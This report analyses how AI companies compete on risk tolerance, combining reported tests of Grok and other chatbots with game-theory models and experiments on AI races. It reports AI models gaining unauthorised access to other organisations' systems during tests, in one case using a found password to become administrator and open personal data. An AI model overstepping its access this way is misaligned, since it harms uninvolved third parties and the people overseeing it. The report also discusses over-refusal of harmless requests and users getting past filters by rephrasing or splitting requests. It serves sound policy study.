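# How AI companies compete on tolerance for product risk, and what this does to safety standards

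## What it means for an AI company to compete on risk

Companies that sell AI models compete on price, speed and ability, and they also differ in how much risk they accept in their products. In a January 2026 test, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. One reporter asked for a picture of a friend's sister in a purple bikini and mentioned that she had not given permission, and Grok produced it. The reporters sent the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined.

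Reuters reporters tested Grok after Musk's social network X had announced new limits on the chatbot's public output (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of the first 55 prompts, and in 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In a second batch later that month, it produced them for 29 of 43 prompts. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed something between the batches or whether the drop was chance.

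Product risk is the chance that a released AI product harms its users, third parties or the company that sells it. Permissiveness is how much a model or its usage policy allows users and customers to do. Grok was the more permissive product in this case, and the product risk fell mainly on the person in the photograph, who may never have used Grok.

### Six choices

A company sets its product risk through its content rules, how thoroughly it tests, when it releases products, what form of access it offers, how much autonomy it gives agents, and which customers it accepts. Taking more risk in any of these areas benefits the company in some way, but other people bear much of the resulting harm.

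Looser content rules attract users whom rivals turn away. In August 2025, xAI began offering verified adult subscribers a "Spicy Mode" for sensual images and video. AI Forensics, a non-profit that audits online platforms, examined more than 20,000 images from xAI's Grok for *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. About 2% of the images showed someone whom a Google model judged to look 18 or younger.

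Companies differ just as widely on violence. In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Scripted prompts can show how readily a chatbot helps, but not how useful that help would be to a real attacker. Still, the differences between products are far too wide to be noise, and a real 13-year-old asking for this help would be in danger, as would his targets.

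Testing takes staff, computing power and above all time, so a company that tests less can sell sooner, but its users then encounter flaws that testing would have caught. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook survey, lists pressure to deploy before adequate testing among the "risk amplifiers" that make every other danger worse. Anthropic acknowledges a similar problem in its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures.

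After a company finishes testing a model, it must still decide when to release it. It might wait, for instance, so that other firms can repair the software weaknesses the model can find, but a faster rival can make sales in the meantime. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that commercial pressure is one reason they push ahead anyway. An ill-judged release can also hurt competitors by changing how regulators treat all AI companies. During a standoff between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a cloud analyst on the "chilling effect" of such reactive regulation and speculated that OpenAI might now think twice before releasing a model.

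Companies can offer different degrees of access to a model. Under restricted access, only approved customers can use it. Through a paid interface, anyone with an account can send requests to a model on the company's computers, where the company can filter requests, keep records and cut off users. With open weights, the company releases the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced) for download, and after that it cannot withdraw the model or enforce its safeguards. In this report, a safeguard is any measure that lowers a product's risk, such as a filter, a trained refusal or an access limit.

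Wider access brings more customers, and open weights bring outside developers who build on the model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the evidence, finds that open weights benefit research and smaller firms, according to BestHub's summary, *What the 2026 International AI Safety Report Reveals About Emerging Risks*. IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, cites the same review's finding that misuse is harder to prevent and trace once the weights are public. Most of the harm from that misuse falls on third parties.

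An agent is a system that plans and uses tools to carry out real tasks. Customers pay for finished work, so an agent that stops to ask permission at every step is worth less to them. But when an agent runs without those stops, its mistakes spread further, which Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* describes as a growing "blast radius". Mills reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, also during testing. Because these models could act, tests that should lower product risk also created risk for organisations that had no part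 in them.

AI companies can also compete for customers on which uses they allow. In early 2026 Anthropic refused a term that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump said in February he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Hours after the Defense Department cut off Claude, OpenAI announced its own deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement leaves broad room for surveillance. The seller gets the contract, while the people under surveillance have no say in it. Anthropic's refusal may not have protected them, since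 another supplier was ready.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

Companies bear part of the harm they cause, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's briefing on the expert review, describes a tension for developers between pressure to deploy and the risk to their reputation. If companies bore the full harm, a company acting only for its shareholders would have reason to take proper care.

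One large gap in liability is that a company can lose no more than it has, so victims bear any loss beyond that. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that "no single insurer" could cover the loss from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to either.

AI companies also share a reputation. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that an incident "involving any frontier AI" (the most capable models of the day) could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models did nothing wrong. A careless company's accident therefore hurts careful companies too, and the careless company bears only a fraction of the damage it does to the industry. This gives every company more reason to want strict rules for its rivals than to be strict on its own.

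Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes the filing for including little about risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because the law requires a prospectus to warn investors and Anthropic did include the danger to humanity. But the criticism seems right about the law, since no comparable filing exists for people who hold no shares.

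### Accidents and misuse

The International AI Safety Report distinguishes malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended limits, from malicious use, where someone deliberately uses it to cause harm. These definitions closely follow the wording in Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. The report's third category is systemic risks, such as disruption to the labour market, which no single release decision controls. The same safeguards affect the risks of malfunction and malicious use differently.

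The number of accidents grows with use. If each conversation has a probability *p* of going seriously wrong by mistake, *N* conversations produce about *N* × *p* accidents. When *p* is one in ten million, ten million conversations a day produce about one accident a day, and a billion produce about a hundred. A company that halves its error rate while tripling its users makes each user safer but has one and a half times as many accidents.

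Misuse depends much more than accidents do on who the users are. Grey and Segerie argue that AI might let one motivated person do what once took a team of experts. Such a person also keeps trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account long before the hundredth. Still, BISI notes that users can get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A filter good enough to make accidents rare may do little against a patient user.

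Turning away half of all users at random would halve the accidents but might not exclude the one dangerous user. Vetting customers for a model that can help build weapons prevents few accidents but perhaps most of the misuse. Open weights are a concern mainly because of misuse, since an attacker who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Agents make it harder to separate accidents from attacks. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its break-ins had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the break-ins were accidents, but the victims suffered the same harm a hacker would have caused.

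### Why permissiveness and danger are different things

A company's refusal rate, or how often its models decline requests, is an unreliable measure of its tolerance for risk because it includes over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests. For example, a nurse might ask about a lethal dose in order to avoid it and get a lecture instead of an answer, which makes no one safer. Removing that refusal improves the product without making it less safe.

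Any safeguard that filters requests will block some harmless ones and allow some harmful ones. A company can block fewer harmless requests by making the safeguard less strict, but then more harmful requests get through. Or it can build a safeguard that distinguishes the two more accurately, which can reduce both kinds of error. Only the first approach relaxes standards, but customers see fewer refusals either way.

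In September 2026 Anthropic released new versions of its models after complaints that the earlier ones refused too many legitimate requests. It promised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on its new model Astra might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic's percentages don't establish that it was loosening its safeguards while OpenAI tightened its own, because they count interventions and leave out how many harmful requests now pass. Without separate figures for legitimate requests refused and harmful requests allowed, a refusal rate is close to meaningless as a measure of safety. Researchers had built tests that measure over-refusal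 separately well before these releases.

A company can also be strict about one risk and still be exposed to another. In the violence test, only Claude consistently discouraged the supposed attackers, doing so in 76% of its responses. But four models from its maker, Anthropic, gained unauthorised access to strangers' systems during tests.

### Written standards, and two claims about competition

Since 2023 the larger companies have put some of these choices in writing in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may release a model at the "High" threshold only with sufficient safeguards, and it promises to pause training at "Critical".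 Some frameworks also refer to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as the internet or a rival's model. The International AI Safety Report counts twelve companies that released or updated frameworks in 2025. These frameworks are mostly voluntary, and companies can revise their own. Companies report a model's safety tests and safeguards in a system card published with the model. They also decide what to disclose, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* relays the international report's warning that economic incentives hinder transparency.

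The effect of competition on such standards is disputed. One view is that it causes a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its standards because others have or might. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its pledge to delay dangerous models so that it applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its releases alone and expects to lose to rivals if it falls behind in using AI to improve AI. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepts that the race exists but blames the companies for it. He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

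The opposite claim is a race to the top, in which rivals copy a company's stricter practice because it wins staff, customers or favour with regulators. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing safety. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. Mowshowitz's reading also includes some evidence for this claim: Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, without waiting for the rest of the industry.

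Formal models can produce either a race to the bottom or a race to the top, depending on what they assume, so the question depends largely on what companies have actually done. Both are causal claims, which are hard to establish. Two companies that loosen a rule in the same month may both have built better filters, or both have yielded to the same government. A race to the bottom requires that one loosened because the other did. The download charts suggest that some customers reward a refusal, but a race to the top also requires a rival to imitate it, and in the Pentagon case the nearest rival signed the contract.

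## Models and experiments on competition and safety, 2013 to 2026

Economists use games to study how competition affects safety. A game is a simplified model in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. It is in a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Players can end up in an equilibrium that all of them dislike, and most of the theory of AI races is about when this happens.

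### An illustration with two companies

Suppose two AI companies each choose between a strict and a loose content policy. The numbers here are made up and stand for profit. If both companies are strict, each earns 10. A company that loosens alone gains 3 from new customers and costs its strict rival 4, but if both loosen, neither takes customers from the other. Each loose product also causes a public backlash that costs each company 1.5, because they share a reputation. The maker of a loose product also pays L in liability to the people it harms.

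So a company that loosens alone earns 10 + 3 − 1.5 − L, or 11.5 − L, while its strict rival earns 10 − 4 − 1.5, or 4.5. If both loosen, two backlashes follow and each company earns 10 − 3 − L, or 7 − L. Each cell in the tables below gives company A's profit first and company B's second.

With low liability, L = 0.5:

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 4.5, 11 |
| A loose | 11, 4.5 | 6.5, 6.5 |

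A earns more by loosening, whatever B does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if B is strict, and 6.5 instead of 4.5 if B is loose. B is in the same position, so both loosen and earn 6.5 each, although each would earn 10 if both stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

With L = 2:

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 4.5, 9.5 |
| A loose | 9.5, 4.5 | 5, 5 |

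Each company now does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria: both companies are strict or both are loose. A company should stay strict if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to loosen. Mistrust alone could therefore lead both to loosen. Some real safety frameworks have a similar matching rule, a competitor clause that lets a company relax a safeguard because of what rivals have done.

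With L = 3:

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 4.5, 8.5 |
| A loose | 8.5, 4.5 | 4, 4 |

Both companies stay strict because each does better that way whatever its rival does. The type of game changes at L = 1.5 and again at L = 2.5. A liability law that raised L from 0.5 to 2 would make an agreement to stay strict much easier to keep, since neither company would gain by breaking it first, but it would not guarantee strict policies.

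The outcome also depends on who suffers the backlash. Suppose a loose product reduced its maker's earnings by 3 and left the rival's unchanged, so that the total damage stayed the same. At L = 0.5, a company that loosened alone would then earn 9.5, less than the 10 it earns by staying strict. If its rival were loose, it would earn 6.5 by loosening and 6 by staying strict. Each company would therefore do best by matching its rival. Shared reputation turns this matching game into a prisoner's dilemma.

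### When ordinary incentives reward safety

In the example, L stands in for several pressures that real companies face. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* when such pressures are strong enough. They began with the standard economics of product safety, in which markets can provide much of the incentive to make products safe. If customers know and care how dangerous a product is, they pay less for it or buy something else. A company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation and invites lawsuits and regulation. With perfect information and well-functioning markets, companies would invest the socially optimal amount in safety.

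AI doesn't fully meet these conditions. Customers can't evaluate a neural network themselves, just as airline passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and the company may not know how safe its own model is. Even well-informed customers may ignore harm to other people. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as drivers.

Liability law and regulation are supposed to fill these gaps by making companies pay for harm or by requiring safeguards. They work poorly if nobody can hold the company responsible. For a company selling facial recognition, for instance, safeguards against abusive uses may cost more than they return. Microsoft asked for regulation of this technology partly for that reason.

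Safety work delays release, which hurts a company most when the first to release a product gains a lasting advantage. The paper assumes that this advantage is at least moderate but acknowledges that it may not exist in AI. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules, and some business research finds that they often do better than the first mover. Where that is true, companies have much less reason to cut safety work to release sooner.

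The paper lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and they correspond closely to the numbers in the two-company example. Companies need to trust that others will be careful (the 50% threshold), and to gain a lot if everyone is (the 10). A careful company should lose little when a rival is careless (the 4), and the careless rival should gain little (the 3). Finally, all of them should suffer if everyone is careless. The advice is fairly practical because a policy can aim to change any one of these numbers.

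### A race for a single prize

Some models assume an extreme first-mover advantage, in which one winner takes everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

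A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium level of safety is

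*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.

With *μ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the chance of disaster to zero, because a team that puts some value on its rival's success takes less risk to prevent it.

Surprisingly, risk can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. With two teams, *μ* = 2 and maximum enmity, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities can be dangerous, though it can help when enmity is low and risk-taking matters more than skill. AI companies publish benchmark scores with most releases, so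 they are closer to the case where every team knows all the capabilities.

In this model only the winner's safety matters, but real companies sell their products side by side. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every player keeps a product. Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology, *x*, and the chance of a catastrophe depends only on the highest *x* chosen, so the most reckless player sets the risk for all. Polborn compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ^α divided by the sum of every player's *x*^α. With a higher α, a small advantage in *x* has a larger effect on the chance of winning.

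The most reckless player sets the risk, so a player who is stricter than someone else gains no safety from it. In any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they therefore all choose the same looseness. How loose they can get depends only on the preferences of the player who most wants to win, however much the others worry about catastrophe. A careful company that holds back therefore loses customers without improving safety, unless the others follow.

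In Polborn's worked example, risk rises in proportion to looseness, and the chance of a catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

P = 1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)],

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning to the keenest player, compared with a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. Take π = 0.1, so that even this player fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win. With two players and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of about 7%. With α = 30 it gives 42%. At α = 3, a player who is 10% looser than an equal rival has 1.3 times the rival's odds of winning, and at α = 30 it has 17 times. Players who badly want to avoid a catastrophe may still take a large risk of one if a slight lead decides the contest.

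### Releasing now or testing longer

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a company's choice between releasing a product and testing it further, over two periods. A product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns its maker 1 per period, while an unsafe one costs its maker L in liability and society D. The company can release the product in the first period, learn from the release whether it is safe, and withdraw it if it isn't. Or it can spend the first period on a beta test, which detects an unsafe product with probability β.

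With only one company and one period, the company would release whenever (1 − λ) − λL is positive, or when λ is below 1/(1 + L). At L = 1 it would accept up to a 50% chance that the product is unsafe, and at L = 9 only 10%. The company's interests match society's when L = D/(1 + C), where C is what customers gain from a safe product beyond what they pay. This L is less than the full damage D because the company doesn't receive the full benefit of a safe product.

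With two companies, whoever releases first keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, if the other arrives later. Suppose that beta tests are perfect, so early release teaches nobody anything, and that the immediate expected payoff E = (1 − λ) − λL is negative. The companies would earn most together by waiting. But each can gain by going first:

gain from going first = δ × (probability that both products are safe) × (*k* − ½),

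where δ is the weight on the second period. If this gain is larger than the expected loss |E|, both release early whatever the other does, and the result is a race to the bottom. If the gain is between half of |E| and all of it, each releases early only if it expects the other to. The authors call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and it has the same structure as the matching game at L = 2.

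For example, suppose δ = 1, L = 1 and *k* = 0.8, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two products' safety. If each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe, the gain from releasing first is 0.11 and the expected loss is 0.04, so both companies release early. At 55% they might release early or wait, and at 60% both wait. These chances are so high only because liability is low. With L = 9, the same conflict would begin at a 10% chance.

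Choi and colleagues also find that similar products make the race worse when tests are perfect. Two models that share foundations are more likely to both be safe, so each company expects a rival in the second period and has more to gain by getting ahead of it.

Competition can also make companies too slow. When products are similar and beta tests are poor, each company can learn a lot about its own product from the other's release. Each may then wait for the other to take the risk, even though their combined earnings would be higher if both released. In the main version of the model, as the chance of an unsafe product rises, the problem changes from releasing too early to releasing too late. When that chance is above about 73%, no company releases early, with or without competition.

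These results depend on companies being able to withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own computers, but not for open weights. The paper nevertheless suggests public support for open-weight models, because cheap alternatives reduce the first mover's advantage. This may weaken one cause of the race, but it would rely on products that companies can't withdraw. The paper's model also treats the two companies as identical and leaves out how much each invests in safety.

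### How fast to develop

Competition affects development as well as release. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research, safety and customers. Safety's share is fixed at 5%, and revenue from customers doesn't count towards the companies' payoffs. This isolates the incentive to develop faster, so the model is of little use for studying permissive products.

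Moving slowly gives safety research time to catch up. Gan measures the benefit as V, the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the companies accept another month of delay if

V ≥ *r*,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, the cost of getting the same payoff a month later. When they race, each accepts it only if

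V ≥ N*r* + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of companies, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is N times larger than under the common rule because each company counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. The second term is the value of taking the prize from another company, which cancels out across the industry.

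With three companies, *r* = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, for a racing company and 0.25% a month under the common rule. Racing companies get through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions, however. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing companies would put half of their computing power into research. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule would help if the race were that dangerous, not how dangerous the race is. The 69 months is also hard to imagine as a policy, since companies would spend just 0.06% of their computing power on research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year,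 the risk would fall only to 47%. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

In this model, one company can still lower the risk by slowing down alone. If one of the three slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Safety work also lowers the risk, but companies respond to it by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, research rises from 50% to 75% of computing power and the risk falls from 75% to 54%. Gan expects that the voluntary accord six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

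The models differ on whether more competitors increase the risk. In Gan's main version, the risk is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams usually increase the danger. But in Polborn's model, the risk is highest with two players, provided that nobody values winning more than they fear a catastrophe. At α = 30 and π = 0.1, his formula gives a risk of 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten.

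The models' results differ because they treat the hazard differently. In Gan's main version, each company counts a smaller share of the hazard as its own when another company joins. In Polborn's model, a catastrophe is equally bad for a player regardless of the number of rivals, but a small advantage is less likely to win against many rivals. Gan also tries a version where every company adds a fixed amount of hazard. Individual companies can then slow down as rivals join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan computed. Theory therefore gives no general reason to think that a market with fewer AI companies is either safer or more dangerous.

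### What people do in a race

All of these models assume that players calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and analysed 338 of them in their main regressions. Most of the others dropped out, ran out of time, failed a comprehension test or never got a partner.

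Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

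A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. This maximum works much like L in the two-company example. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each player sticks to one action. Two Safe players earn 59 points each. Against a Safe opponent, an Unsafe player can expect about 109 points when the maximum is 10%, but only 49 when it is 60%. Against an Unsafe opponent at 60%, a Safe player can expect about 5 points and an Unsafe player about 27. Unsafe is therefore the better choice against either opponent at 10%, while at 60% it is better to match the opponent's action.

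Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%. The researchers added the 10% condition later, and players chose Unsafe more often there than at the higher levels. (One figure caption in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree on the direction.)

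The other findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. This fits the idea that companies match each other, but the researchers warn that it doesn't prove cause and effect.

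Falling behind may well make people reckless, as the paper's title claims, but the experiment's evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But this result is only just statistically significant when the regression includes players' first-round choices (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the regression leaves them out (p = 0.113). In the simpler regressions, the estimate has the opposite sign.

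*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game played by language models, and a version for more than two companies. The models showed what the subtitle calls "extreme policies", while people varied more.

Games like this can't show how real companies behave. Participants played for points, while a company's decision passes through executives, engineers, lawyers and investors who may disagree. An Unsafe choice could ruin only the player who made it, so the experiment leaves out harm to bystanders. Because no group developed the technology alone, the experiment can't measure how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The rules also made Unsafe faster and more rewarding, so only market evidence can show whether permissive AI products really earn more.

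### When customers want different things

The race models above leave out customers' preferences about safety. Some buyers, such as a bank that fears a scandal, will pay for a cautious product, while others will pay for a permissive one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is closer to a real market because it includes consumer demand. In its model, each company chooses how much to produce, competition is more intense when the products are more similar, and the number of accidents grows in proportion to use. If a cautious and a permissive chatbot appeal to different customers, they count as less similar in this model, so their makers compete less intensely.

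The two-company example can include such customers too. Return to L = 0.5, where both companies loosened, and suppose that cautious customers pay an extra 3 to a company that is the only strict one:

| | B strict | B loose |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | 10, 10 | 7.5, 11 |
| A loose | 11, 7.5 | 6.5, 6.5 |

If B is loose, A now does better by staying strict, with a payoff of 7.5 instead of 6.5. If B is strict, A still does better by loosening. The market therefore settles with one strict company and one loose one. Each company would prefer to be the loose one, so whichever commits to loosening first does better.

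Cautious customers have more influence if they take business away from the permissive company. Suppose a company that loosens its standards while the other stays strict also loses 2 in sales to these customers. It then earns 9 instead of 11, less than the 10 it would earn by staying strict. Each company now does best by being strict, whatever the other does. This can produce a race to the top, but only if the permissive company loses customers, which it won't if the cautious buyers were never going to use its product.

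It also requires that customers can tell which product is safer, which Askell and colleagues doubted for AI. Customers notice when a model refuses a request, but they can't easily check how well the company tested it for dangerous abilities. Companies may therefore compete on the kinds of caution that customers notice and neglect the rest. Where the market splits between strict and permissive products, the strict ones don't protect people harmed by the permissive ones.

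## From withheld models to public chatbots, 2019 to early 2023

In 2019 an AI developer could withhold a language model without losing much revenue, because hardly anyone was paying for one. The large developers mostly kept their strongest models to themselves or released them slowly. By the spring of 2023, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were all offering chatbots to the public, even though the chatbots regularly produced made-up information.

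### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text by predicting one word at a time, on February 14, 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model and its training data. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

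In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a ten-point scale.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
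| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

The last step doubled the size of the model but added only 0.19 points, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release the full version. This was an early argument from marginal risk, with the company's own previous release as the baseline. The weakness of such an argument is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over a series of releases.

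Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for causes including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too inaccurate to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one article in a hundred were synthetic, about 84% of the articles it flagged would be written by humans. After nine months, however, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

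Other developers copied the policy. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a small version of its own text generator. This looks like a modest race to the top, though none of these groups gave up much revenue by joining it.

It also didn't last. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. In November OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already public, and said it was completing the staged release mainly as a test case for future developers. As in Polborn's model, the least cautious developer set the level of risk for everyone.

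OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, only through an interface on its own computers. Approved developers could use it from June 2020, and the company dropped the waiting list in November 2021. This arrangement let OpenAI keep control of the safeguards and sell access to the model.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI took the same approach with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It introduced the system in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. It had removed explicit sexual and violent images from the training data, and it blocked prompts that broke its content rules. Users couldn't upload photographs of real people's faces to edit them.

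On August 22, 2022, the London start-up Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator. The licence forbade various harmful uses, and the standard software included a filter for sexual images, but anyone running the model on their own computer could turn the filter off.

OpenAI relaxed two of its limits in the next six weeks. It allowed users to edit real faces on September 19 and opened DALL-E 2 to everyone on September 28. The company credited better filters and what it had learned from earlier users. That explanation is plausible, since OpenAI had started inviting a million people from the waiting list in July, before Stable Diffusion came out. But Stable Diffusion probably hastened the change, because once people could download a comparable generator, the waiting list protected the public much less and still lost OpenAI customers.

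### Why Google and Meta held back

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT. From August 2022 it let some members of the public try a limited version through its AI Test Kitchen app. At a staff meeting that December, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. According to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022), Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, answered that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving "more conservatively". He pointed out that the models make things up, for example that elephants lay the largest eggs. Billions of people relied on Google for answers, while ChatGPT had just passed a million users.

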